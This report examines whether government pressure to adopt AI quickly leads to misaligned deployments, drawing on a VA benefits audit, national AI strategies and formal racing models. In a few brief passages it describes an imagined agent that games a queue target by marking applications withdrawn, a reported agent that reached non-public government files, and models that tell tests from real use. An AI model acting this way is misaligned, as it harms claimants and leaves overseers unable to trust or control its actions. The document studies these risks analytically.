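# Pressure to adopt AI quickly in public administration and the risk of misaligned deployments

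## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI), and simpler kinds of automation, to assess benefit claims, choose tax returns for audit, search police footage for faces and draft official letters. Many governments want to do much more of this soon. They describe AI as a race, and increasingly as one won by the country that adopts the technology fastest. Critics worry that an agency under this pressure will start using systems before it can test, monitor or stop them, and that members of the public will be harmed as a result.

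A recent case from the United States shows both why people worry and why the worry is hard to test. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. In May 2020 it began phasing in software that extracts data from scanned documents and applies fixed rules. If a claim satisfies the rules, the software can grant it and write the letter with no human involved. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 of these grants, made over a year, of which at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural flaw. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and most letters left out the findings in the survivor's favour, although federal law entitles survivors to a proper account of both. Yet the available evidence supported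 most of the grants. At least 2 percent led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million.

An analyst had reported the missing evidence lists in April 2020, but the responsible office closed the report that month without acting. The office's quality checklist for automated decisions was weaker than the one for manual claims. The VA Office of Inspector General has since closed two of its three recommendations, but the main one, to make the decisions comply with the law, is still open.

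A flawed system went live, weak checks let the flaws persist, and some money was misdirected. But the rollout dates from 2020, and its stated aims were speed, accuracy and consistency. The audit does not link the rollout to talk of an AI race.

### Four steps, each of which can fail

The worry makes sense only as a chain:

1. Leaders describe AI as a race to adopt.
2. That description changes what officials gain and lose, so that launching early earns credit and delay costs it.
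3. Agencies put systems into live use before they can test, monitor or stop them.
4. People suffer harm that earlier checks would have prevented.

Evidence for one step doesn't necessarily support the next, so it matters which step each later finding bears on. For example, leaders can demand speed and not get it. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, pressed agencies from the top down to adopt AI. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that tying AI to job cuts may have made adoption harder.

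AI systems can also enter public sector work without any order from above. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public workers in ten countries in March 2025. Among those in the European Union, 65% used generative AI at work, while only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. More than half of all respondents said they had too little guidance. AI use appears to have outpaced oversight, but individual workers seem to have driven it, not ministers.

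Agencies also hurry for reasons that predate AI. Katz (2026), in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, attributes wrong decisions on veterans' claims to the push to clear a queue. One veteran received a denial letter that discussed medical problems he did not have. He thought the text had been copied and pasted from someone else's file, an error that can happen without AI or a race to adopt it.

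### A race to build and a race to use

"AI race" long meant a contest to develop the most capable model. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that frontier capability will win the race, and China as betting on adoption, scale and the integration of AI into physical systems. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, cites Brookings researcher Kyle Chan's view that China is running "a different kind of race", one of diffusion, meaning the widespread adoption of a technology. Asia Times describes China's "AI Plus" programme as pushing models into manufacturing, health care and government services.

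The intellectual case for the second race owes much to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. According to UBS's summary, Ding uses three industrial revolutions to argue that national power depends more on how well a technology spreads through an economy than on who invents it. Britain led in steam and still lost its dominance to Germany and the United States. This argument is about whole economies and does not establish that a particular benefits office should launch a particular tool by spring. Leaders add that inference when they set agencies deadlines for adoption, as the Pentagon did in its January 2026 memo on AI.

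A race to develop AI tempts a company to cut short the testing of a new model, whereas a race to adopt it tempts an agency to cut short the testing of a system on the agency's own cases. An agency can make this mistake even with a well-tested model, and the system may rest on techniques that are decades old.

Slow adoption can also be unsafe. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US government must adopt AI steadily now, partly to avoid rushing to adopt it in a later crisis, but also warns that haste could lead to unsafe deployment.

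### Four kinds of system

*Fixed-rule automation* applies conditions that people wrote in advance, as the VA's survivor-benefit software does. Many engineers would not call it AI. This report includes it because agencies have used it long enough for auditors and inquiries to examine it, and because it raises the same question of who checked the system. A defective rule gives the same wrong answer whenever it applies.

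A *predictive risk score* is a number that a statistical model calculates from past records to estimate how likely something is. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) discusses the VA's REACH VET programme, which uses such models to identify veterans at elevated risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Even if its code has no faults, a model can flag some people needlessly and miss others, and the balance between these two error rates depends on where the agency sets the cut-off.

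*General-purpose models* can perform a wide variety of tasks, usually in response to written instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these models' abilities as "jagged", meaning that they do well at some hard tasks and fail at some that look easier. Much of their use in government is routine. Over 70% of the generative AI users in the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues used it to write emails. A mistake in fluent prose is easy to miss, and it may not recur in the same form.

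*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an *agent* as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. An agent may therefore change a record before an official checks its work.

Real products mix these kinds. The VA's Automated Decision Support tool uses machine learning to gather the facts of a claim and present them to an employee, who decides the claim.

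### What counts as misaligned deployment

A misaligned deployment is a system in official use whose actual target or behaviour differs from what the law and the agency's purpose require. AI researchers generally use "misaligned" for a model whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Here the term also covers the rules, letters and office routine around the model. A deployment can become misaligned in three ways, which can be illustrated with an imaginary office that pays a housing allowance.

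People may set the wrong rule or target. Suppose the law requires an office to assess income month by month, but the office's software divides annual income by twelve. A fruit picker who earned everything between June and September appears to have had wages in January and receives a demand for repayment, even though the software runs exactly as written. Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong in much this way.

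A deployment can also fail when the rule and the goal are right, because the outputs are wrong and nobody notices. Suppose the office uses a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' letters, and one summary in fifty leaves out the sentence that matters. Caseworkers with forty files a day read the summary and not the letter, so they don't catch the omission.

Finally, a model may behave in ways its deployers did not intend. Suppose an office tells an agent to clear incomplete applications within ten days. Marking a file "withdrawn by applicant" also removes it from the queue, so the agent starts doing that. No official chose this rule, and a lawyer reading the instructions would not find it. An agent can also cause trouble for a government that never deployed it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports Australia's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had reached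 non-public files on a government statistics site.

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A lawyer can catch the problem with the income rule before launch. Finding the bad summaries requires regularly checking a sample against the original letters, and the agent needs realistic trials and tight limits on what it may change. The categories can overlap. At the VA, people wrote a decision template that left out evidence, and the flaw survived because the checklist did not cover it.

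In a harder case, a legislature decides that anyone who misses one appointment loses a month's allowance, with no exceptions. The office's system reads the attendance records correctly, stops the payment and sends a lawful notice, and a family cannot pay its rent. Many people would call this cruel, but it is not a misaligned deployment, because the system did what the law required. Better testing would not have prevented the harm, since the system had no fault to fix and clerks working by hand would have had to reach the same result. If harsh policy counted as misalignment, disputes over welfare policy would be treated as evidence about technology, and the fourth step of the claim, harm that checks would have prevented, would lose its meaning.

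This exclusion applies only under two conditions. First, the policy must have a legal basis, and a minister's word is not enough to establish one. If a court later finds that the rule never had a legal basis, the deployment was misaligned from its first day. Second, the system must carry out the policy faithfully. It does not if the law lets officials excuse an absence for good cause but the software has no field for recording one. The definition does leave out a real effect of automation, which can make a harsh law harsher in practice by removing clerks who used to overlook some violations, but that effect should be debated as a question about the law.

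The definition also includes cases milder than the name suggests. The VA's survivor letters qualify, though most recipients were entitled to the benefit. Whether a deployment is misaligned is a separate question from how much harm it does.

### Why a public agency is not a firm

Unlike a shopper who dislikes a company's chatbot, a widow claiming survivor's compensation can't go elsewhere. The agency therefore can't learn of a bad product from falling sales, as a firm can, and has to wait for complaints, appeals and audits. At the VA, six years passed between the analyst's report and the published review.

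Official decisions also carry legal force. A government can collect a wrongly calculated debt unless the person contests it, which takes time and a letter they can understand. The favourable findings missing from the VA's notices bind later decision-makers, but a survivor who never hears of them may not know to rely on them in a dispute.

An error in a shared rule also affects everyone under that rule at once, whereas one clerk's misunderstanding affects only that clerk's files. Correcting the rule likewise helps all future claimants at once, which is a fair point in automation's favour. Insurers and credit agencies share some of these features, so the contrast with them is one of degree.

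These differences make *oversight capacity* important, meaning the staff, skills, data access and authority an agency needs to test, monitor, correct and stop a system. Langevin counts procurement specialists, privacy experts and programme managers as well as data scientists, and finds that this capacity varies widely across US agencies. Some chief AI officers have dedicated staff, while others hold the post alongside unrelated duties. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, adds that a government cannot shift its public responsibility onto vendors.

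*Assurance* is the work of producing evidence that a system is fit for its use, before and during deployment. An agency can buy some of this work from a contractor, but it cannot judge the evidence or act on it without capacity of its own. Assurance is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

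### What each kind of evidence can show

Strategy documents establish what leaders say, which is only the first step. Theories of competition explain how pressure could shorten testing, but not how often it does. The inventories of AI systems that agencies publish help show the pace of adoption. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) combines them with jobs data, official memoranda and interviews, and finds that US adoption has accelerated. An inventory entry does not, however, show whether the tool gives correct answers.

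Audits and inquiries are the best evidence on weak checks and the resulting harm, because investigators can read the files. The VA's inspectors, for example, examined 160 automated grants in detail. But such investigations come late, cover one programme at a time and often begin where someone already suspects a problem, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is.

Error rates look more precise than they are. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) covers an April 2026 House hearing at which a VA official said that average processing time had fallen from 141 days to 81 since January 2025 and that accuracy exceeded 94%. A congressman replied that accuracy was 83.31% when measured by whole claims. Both accuracy figures can be right because a claim contains several issues, and an error on one makes the whole claim count as wrong. Neither figure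 isolates the effect of the software, which would require comparing similar claims processed with and without it.

Press and incident reports are often the first to reveal a fault. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) relays VA employees' accounts of an automated tool whose mistakes can delay or deny benefits. Such accounts are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how often the errors occur. Headlines can also overstate a problem. WFDD's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) covers the audit that found the evidence supported most of the grants.

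Surveys record what workers say they do. The survey by Esnaashari and colleagues recruited respondents from an online panel and did not weight their answers, so its percentages describe the respondents better than they describe any civil service. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as whether time pressure makes people check a machine's advice less carefully, but volunteers working on invented case files may not behave like caseworkers handling real ones. Trials in working offices come closer to real conditions, but they usually last a few months and involve willing staff.

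The second step, the change in officials' incentives, is the hardest to observe because officials seldom write down that they skipped a test to please a minister. The best evidence comes from inquiries that can demand emails and sworn testimony, but the fullest of these concern systems that governments launched before anyone spoke of a race to adopt AI.

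## What government strategies say about speed

The first step of the claim, that leaders describe AI as a race to adopt, is the easiest to check because governments publish their strategies. But race language commits a leader to very little, so an official who wants to know what it means for her office will look for dates, reporting duties and money. Four features of each strategy help to separate slogans from orders: its race language, any target for speed, any matching target for checks, and who stands to gain or lose.

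### The Pentagon memo

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy as a six-page memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth, to senior commanders and officials. It is probably the plainest official statement of the race to adopt AI. Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He adds that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

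He does not define "alignment". If he means what AI researchers mean by it, and not agreement between offices as a manager might, he has ranked the two risks in advance for every system. The strategy covers both tools that draft emails and tools that help choose targets, and a tester would want to rank the risks separately for each.

The memo also includes measures to enforce this ranking. Hegseth names seven "pace-setting projects", among them AI agents for battle management and GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial models to three million civilian and military staff. Each project has a single accountable leader, and its intended users must give a first demonstration within six months. The Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how quickly the projects deploy and report the figures to the deputy secretary every month. Every military department, command and agency had 30 days to name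 at least three more projects, which the office will rank "by speed and impact".

Hegseth also directs the office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this "a primary procurement criterion". The order requires the department to be able to deploy within 30 days, not to install every release. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* reports that participants in a Harvard student debate described the 30-day deployment as mandatory. A programme manager could easily read it the same way.

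Within those 30 days, staff would have to connect the model to the department's software, clear it for security and test it on the department's own tasks. Test results from the previous model help only in part, since a new one may fail on different questions. Being able to update quickly can also make a department safer, because new models are often more reliable and a slow update leaves known faults in use. That benefit depends on the new model being better, which the department still has to check before switching.

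The department's research chief must also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive requirements that do not come from a statute. The "blockers" Hegseth wants it to address include data sharing, contracting, hiring, "test and evaluation and certification", and the formal approvals that a system needs before it can run on the department's networks. He probably regards testing rules as obstacles in their own right, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", but he could instead mean that the board should remove whatever slows testing down, which would help the testers. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes a speech in which Hegseth said that barriers in these areas, including testing, "are now treated as operational risks".

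The board's power covers the department's own rules, but not requirements set by Congress. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, note that both armed services committees put provisions on AI governance, oversight and assessment into their versions of the 2026 defence bill.

Funding rules add to the pressure to adopt AI quickly. Future funding will depend "principally" on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. An office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office has seven days to justify the refusal. Mission impact, if measured well, should count against a system that works badly, but it is far harder to measure than usage.

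Hegseth asks for benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, aimed at what he calls ideological "tuning". This is the only task resembling a check that has a deadline. He also asks for criteria for "robust experimentation" but gives no date. He sets no target for error rates, incident reporting or the time it takes to switch off a faulty system.

At least on paper, officials gain by launching AI systems and have to explain themselves if they hold back, which is the second step of the claim. Annett and Giordano, of the US National Defense University, warn that the drive to accelerate can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation. They are making a judgement about incentives and cite no test that anyone skipped.

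The memo applies to a military department, however, and may not represent civilian agencies. Armed forces have opponents who may field a system first, and supporters of the strategy in the Harvard debate argued that falling behind technologically was the most dangerous risk of all. A housing office has no such opponent, though its claimants still lose out when it is slow. But the memo covers much more than weapons. One of the seven projects is a "playbook" for deploying agents in the department's office work, which has much more in common with civilian administration.

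### Washington, London and Brussels

Race language is just as prominent in the main US civilian strategy, but the orders are much weaker. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" in its title and opens with a quotation from President Trump about competitors who "race to exploit these technologies". The text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), consists largely of recommended actions. It identifies slow adoption in large organisations as the main bottleneck and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry, but not in government offices. For agencies, it recommends a mandate that all employees who could benefit from the most advanced language models get access and training "to the maximum extent practicable", but it gives no date.

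The plan also gives no date for the guidance meant to help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with the law, though it proposes meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year. Civilian agencies' binding duties to test high-impact AI come from a separate order, the budget office's memorandum M-25-21. The plan's clearest financial threat is to states, which could lose federal AI funding if they regulate AI in ways that Washington considers burdensome, while agencies lose no money for adopting AI slowly.

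One recommendation is for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare their adoption of AI with that of rivals' security services and adjust their plans accordingly. But the White House also lists the lack of clear governance and risk standards among the causes of slow adoption, which implies that clearer standards would help agencies move faster.

British ministers talk more about the country's rank in AI than about a race. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), prepared by the AI adviser Matt Clifford, begins by placing Britain third among the world's AI markets. The government accepted all 50 of its recommendations, according to Deloitte's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The plan's central idea for public services is "Scan → Pilot → Scale", or looking for promising tools, trying them on a small scale and expanding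 them. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* uses the same sequence. If expansion follows even when a pilot goes badly, the pilot only delays deployment and is not a real check on it.

The language was stronger a year later. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, states the ambition to make Britain "the fastest adopting AI country in the G7". She does not explain how to measure this. The government counts 38 of the 50 actions as done and gives dates for particular tools. For example, Extract, which turns planning documents into data, was due to reach all English councils that wanted it by spring 2026.

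The most ambitious timetable is for a tool to help planners decide applications. The department published a tender in November 2025, set a target of May 2026 for regional-scale trials, and wants the tool ready for national use in 2027. It hopes at first to halve the time taken to decide the simplest applications, and eventually to make decisions almost instant. The update contains no maximum error rate that the tool must meet before national use.

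The government does fund checks on AI. It has given £240 million to the AI Security Institute, which has tested 30 of the most advanced models. It has also set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Both are useful to councils, but neither shows whether a planning tool works on a particular council's applications. The fund's first round was due to open in spring 2026, when Extract was due to reach councils.

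The European Union's strategy uses the least race language. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) sets out an "AI first policy", under which companies and public bodies are to consider AI whenever they tackle a problem, while weighing its benefits and risks. The closest it comes to race language is the aim "to ensure Europe stays ahead" in the accompanying announcement, *Commission launches two strategies to speed up AI uptake in European industry*. The Commission promises public administrations a shared toolbox, practical guidance and support for generative AI pilots, but sets no adoption deadline. Much of the motive is industrial, since public demand would help European AI start-ups grow.

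The Commission relies mainly on the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI, for checks, and promises further guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It also concedes that "a significant number of Member States" had not yet set up the authorities responsible for applying the Act. In a survey it cites, 52% of public managers reported that their administration already had at least one AI system. A government can therefore have systems in use before its supervisors are in place, even without an adoption deadline.

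### China's targets and the DeepSeek rush

In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, China's cabinet, the State Council, sets a target of over 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It does not specify what these are percentages of. The targets apply to the economy and society at large, and none applies to government offices. Officials are to introduce AI in those offices "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion", although its role in public governance should grow significantly by 2027. The State Council also calls for better assessment and monitoring of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and biased algorithms, but sets no deadline or numerical target for this.

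Local governments began adopting AI quickly six months before these targets were set. In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which drew worldwide attention. By early February, Shenzhen's Longgang district had connected R1 to its systems to support over 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Thome (2025), in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March. In state media, China Daily's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (2025) describes local governments as "racing to embrace" new technology, and Wang (2025), in *AI 'employees' help streamline city services*, says they were "rushing" to use DeepSeek while the public had mixed feelings.

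Many of the uses were modest. Beijing's tool advised businesses on registration and forms. Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees". They corrected document formatting with over 95% accuracy, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025). Guiyang went further and used DeepSeek in an emergency dispatch system that can recommend first aid. Futian published governance rules alongside its launch, and Shenzhen's government assured residents that it had tested the model rigorously. But a district that finished deploying the model in early February had at most a few weeks to test it, because it was released in January. About two months after the release, Thome found no widespread reports of failures.

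The rush shows that agencies can hurry without a national deadline. Local rewards may have played a part, though the clearest documented ones go to companies. Under the Shenzhen government's *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南* (2025), a guide for firms applying to a city fund, a developer can receive up to 5 million yuan for a government AI product that is already in real use. Assessors may consult reports from performance and safety tests, among other evidence.

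China's central government issued guidance on these models in October 2025, some eight months after Longgang's launch. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China wrote with the state planning commission, warn officials against "digital formalism", roughly the use of technology for show. They tell officials to avoid the "blind pursuit of technological leadership", building systems without prior review, and forcing staff to use them. Counties should normally share the models of higher-level governments instead of building their own. Departments should thoroughly test a model's outputs, functions and security weaknesses before launch and monitor its accuracy afterwards. They must also have a process for reviewing the content of any model that serves the public.

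The guidelines cover checks in more detail than any of the other strategies, and the warnings suggest that Beijing saw adoption for show as a real danger. But the guidelines serve mainly as a "basic reference" and set no penalty for a department that ignores them.

Local enthusiasm soon returned with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, even as the central government urged caution. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state firms not to install it on office devices. That same month, Shenzhen's Longgang district held an OpenClaw conference with free installation and offered companies subsidies of up to 2 million yuan a year, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. Futian, another Shenzhen district, launched its own version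 for government work, which China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) praises for its efficiency. A local version may well be safer than the original, so Futian did not necessarily defy the warning.

### Targets for speed and targets for checks

| Text | Race language | Target for speed | Target for checks | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon memo, Department of War | Throughout | Latest models within 30 days of release; monthly speed reports | "Objectivity" benchmarks within 90 days; none for errors | Funding depends on use and mission impact |
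| US Action Plan, White House | Title and opening | No date for agencies | Meetings twice a year; guidance undated | States with "burdensome" AI rules may lose funds |
| UK plan and update, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Rankings, such as "fastest adopting" in the G7 | Dates for particular tools | Money for assurance; no pass mark for those tools | Suppliers gain contracts; no stated penalty for slow departments |
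| Apply AI, European Commission | Little | None for public bodies | No dates; relies on the AI Act | Pilots and European suppliers gain |
| "AI Plus", State Council | Little, apart from "take the lead" | Over 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, across society | No dates | General incentives, not spelled out |
| Government model guidelines, Cyberspace Administration of China | Warning against chasing leadership | None | Testing before launch | No stated penalty |

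The gap between the third and fourth columns exists partly because deadlines suit launches better than tests. Testers who must finish by a set date may test less. It would be better to pair the launch date with a condition the system must meet first, such as a maximum error rate. China's guidelines come closest to this. They call for tests before launch and repairs where the tests reveal problems, but they don't define what counts as passing. When a text sets a firm launch date but no firm condition, an official who is short of time knows that her superiors will ask about the date.

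Outside the military, the clearest personal incentive for speed comes from the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office, he added that the government will assess ministers and directors general on how they carry out the change. Business Today's *World's first AI-run government* (2026) lists the criteria as speed of adoption, quality of implementation and the ability to redesign work around AI. Because quality counts, a minister who launches a bad system quickly should not get the top rating, but much depends on who judges quality and how soon.

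### Rhetoric and its limits as evidence

Leaders may talk about races to impress voters, and civil servants may know to ignore it. The US Action Plan fits this reading fairly well, since its most combative words are at the front and its recommendations for agencies have no dates. Kendall's G7 ambition, which has no measure attached, fits it too. British ministers also want AI in public services to save money, and the government estimates that digitising the public sector could save up to £45 billion a year. Much of the pressure to adopt AI would probably remain without the race language.

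Several governments pair speed with safeguards. Kendall writes that Britain will succeed only if people are confident that the technology is safe, and the White House wants military AI to be "secure and reliable". This concern for safety has substance where money or law backs it, as with Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Act.

The reply is much weaker in the Pentagon's case. Hegseth addressed his memo to the people who run the department, and he tied reports, rankings and budgets to its demands. Voters are unlikely to care about a monthly figure for deployment speed, but project leaders have good reason to care if they know the deputy secretary will see it.

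The memo is evidence of what a leader demanded, but not of whether the department put a new model into use within 30 days or whether the Barrier Removal Board waived any tests. Some offices may have tested more carefully than required, while others may have signed the forms without testing anything. The British government itself counted the 38 completed actions, and "fully deployed" in the Chinese count could describe anything from a website chatbot to a system that dispatches ambulances.

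## Theories of why competition might shorten testing

Leaders clearly ask for speed, but it is less clear why officials who will have to answer for a faulty system would shorten its testing to deliver it faster. The best-known formal explanation is about the race to build AI, and it applies only partly to the race to use AI.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

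A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, so it can expect to gain εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk, ε, of disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams keep trimming until the gain and the loss balance, which happens at

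s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if that fraction is 1 or more. With µ = 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) settle at s = 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster, although both would be better off if both were careful. Five such rivals settle at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two rivals were only half as hostile, they would choose full safety.

More information raises the chance of disaster, from a half to two thirds if the two bitter rivals know their own capabilities or each other's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind.

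### Why a tax office is not in this race

EA Forum's *AI race* gives two conditions for applying the model to other technologies: the first team to develop the technology must get a disproportionate share of the benefits, and relaxing precautions must speed a team up. A tax office meets only the second condition, since it can launch sooner by testing less. If Denmark's tax office starts choosing audits with a new AI system before Norway's does, Norway doesn't collect any less tax. Norway may even gain, because it can see what went wrong in Denmark before buying anything. Enmity between the two is close to zero, and in the version of the model where no team knows any team's capability, zero enmity gives full safety however many tax offices there are.

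In the model, every team loses everything in a disaster, which gives even a reckless team some reason to be careful. A faulty benefits system, however, mainly hurts claimants, who have no say in how long the agency tests it. The agency may therefore have less to lose from an accident than the model's teams do, although it also has less to gain from winning.

The model fits better where someone loses by coming second, as with armed forces. It may also fit suppliers, if the firm that wins a city's benefits contract can expect to keep it for ten years. Firms bidding for such a contract have good reason to promise an early launch date, and the city then has to keep to that date.

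### Orders, imitation, norms and offers

A public office can face pressure to adopt AI even when it has no competitors. In *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (first published in 1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that organisations in the same field grow alike, and that the state and the professions now drive this more than market competition does. They call the processes behind it coercive, mimetic and normative.

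Coercive pressure comes from whoever controls an organisation's money or legal authority. DiMaggio and Powell saw it at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration slashed the government funding it relied on. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* describes the station as under pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. The Pentagon memo's monthly speed reports put project leaders under similar pressure, whether or not they believe China will launch first.

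Mimetic pressure is the pressure to copy others when nobody is sure what works. An agency head who cannot judge a tool may reason that the neighbouring agencies wouldn't all have bought it if it were bad. Copying takes less effort than testing, and it spreads the blame if the tool fails. But the neighbours may have reasoned the same way, and a model that works on one town's records can fail on another's. The rush by Chinese local governments to deploy DeepSeek looks like imitation, but they could also have acted independently, since a capable new model became available to all of them in the same week.

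Normative pressure comes from professional standards, such as a shared idea among managers of what a modern office looks like. It can slow a launch as well as hasten one. In *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) count fairness, transparency and auditability among the norms that affect government AI, and data-protection law and procurement rules among the coercive pressures. An agency with strict auditors and a cautious legal department might face all three pressures and test for longer as a result. Nikiforova and colleagues drew their 13 obstacles to responsible adoption from 43 studies and the comments of 21 experts, then used the theory to interpret them. Their work shows that the theory can describe government AI, but not that the pressures shorten tests.

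Vendors can add to the pressure. Suppose a supplier offers a tool free for a year, but only to agencies that sign by the end of the month. The agency knows how much money it would lose by waiting, but has no estimate of the harm that skipping a test could cause. Purchasing rules may not help much. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue that standard government procurement assesses cost, the vendor's stability and contract performance, but not where a model's training data came from or how well the model withstands attack.

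The industry may also have helped spread the talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations appears to have shaped the Biden administration's belief that it was racing China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). But influence over a White House's views on AGI is weak evidence about what happens when a benefits office buys software.

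### How long should an agency test?

A small model illustrates how these pressures could change a launch date. Its numbers do not represent any real agency.

An agency tests a system for *t* months and then launches it. If it launched without any testing, the expected harm would be H. Testing finds faults, quickly at first and then more slowly, so the expected harm left at launch is H·e^(−kt), where k measures how effective the testing is. (Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and has nothing to do with enmity.) Each month of delay costs b, because people wait longer for a better service. The agency wants the smallest total of harm and delay:

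H·e^(−kt) + b·t

It should keep testing as long as another month prevents more harm than the delay costs. The best stopping point is

t* = ln(kH/b)/k

If H = 100, k = 0.3 and b = 3, each month of testing removes about 26% of the remaining harm. The first month prevents 26 points of harm, well above b. The eighth prevents 3.2 points and the ninth only 2.4, so the agency should stop after 7.7 months, with 10 points of expected harm left.

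Adding a political reward of 3 points for each month saved raises the loss per month of delay from 3 points to 6 for the official in charge, and testing falls to 5.4 months. If the agency also counts only 30% of the harm, because claimants bear the rest, testing falls to 1.35 months and 67 points of harm remain.

| Case | Months of testing | Harm left at launch | Harm plus true cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
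| No pressure, all harm counted | 7.7 | 10 | 33 |
| Political reward for speed | 5.4 | 20 | 36 |
| Only 30% of harm counted | 3.7 | 33 | 44 |
| Reward, and only 30% counted | 1.35 | 67 | 71 |
| Testing twice as effective, no pressure | 5.0 | 5 | 20 |
| Testing twice as effective, reward, and only 30% counted | 1.8 | 33 | 39 |

The last column leaves out the political reward, since the public gains nothing from it.

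With these numbers, ignoring claimants' losses shortens testing more than the political reward does. An agency that is under no pressure to hurry but counts only 30% of the harm tests for less time than a racing agency that counts all of it. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, see the same split in the histories of steam boilers and social media, where those who moved first took the benefits and people with little say bore the costs. They blame the fear of falling behind, but in the model the split shortens testing even without that fear. The two pressures together shorten testing more than either does alone, and with a somewhat larger reward (6 points a month), an agency that counts 30% of the harm wouldn't test at all.

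Better testing can let an agency launch a safer system sooner. If k doubles to 0.6, with no political reward and all harm counted, the agency needs 5.0 months of testing, almost three months less than before, and the remaining harm halves to 5. Speed and safety conflict only while the quality of testing stays fixed. An agency can improve its testing by hiring testers who know benefits law, keeping a good set of past cases with known answers, or getting access to the vendor's logs.

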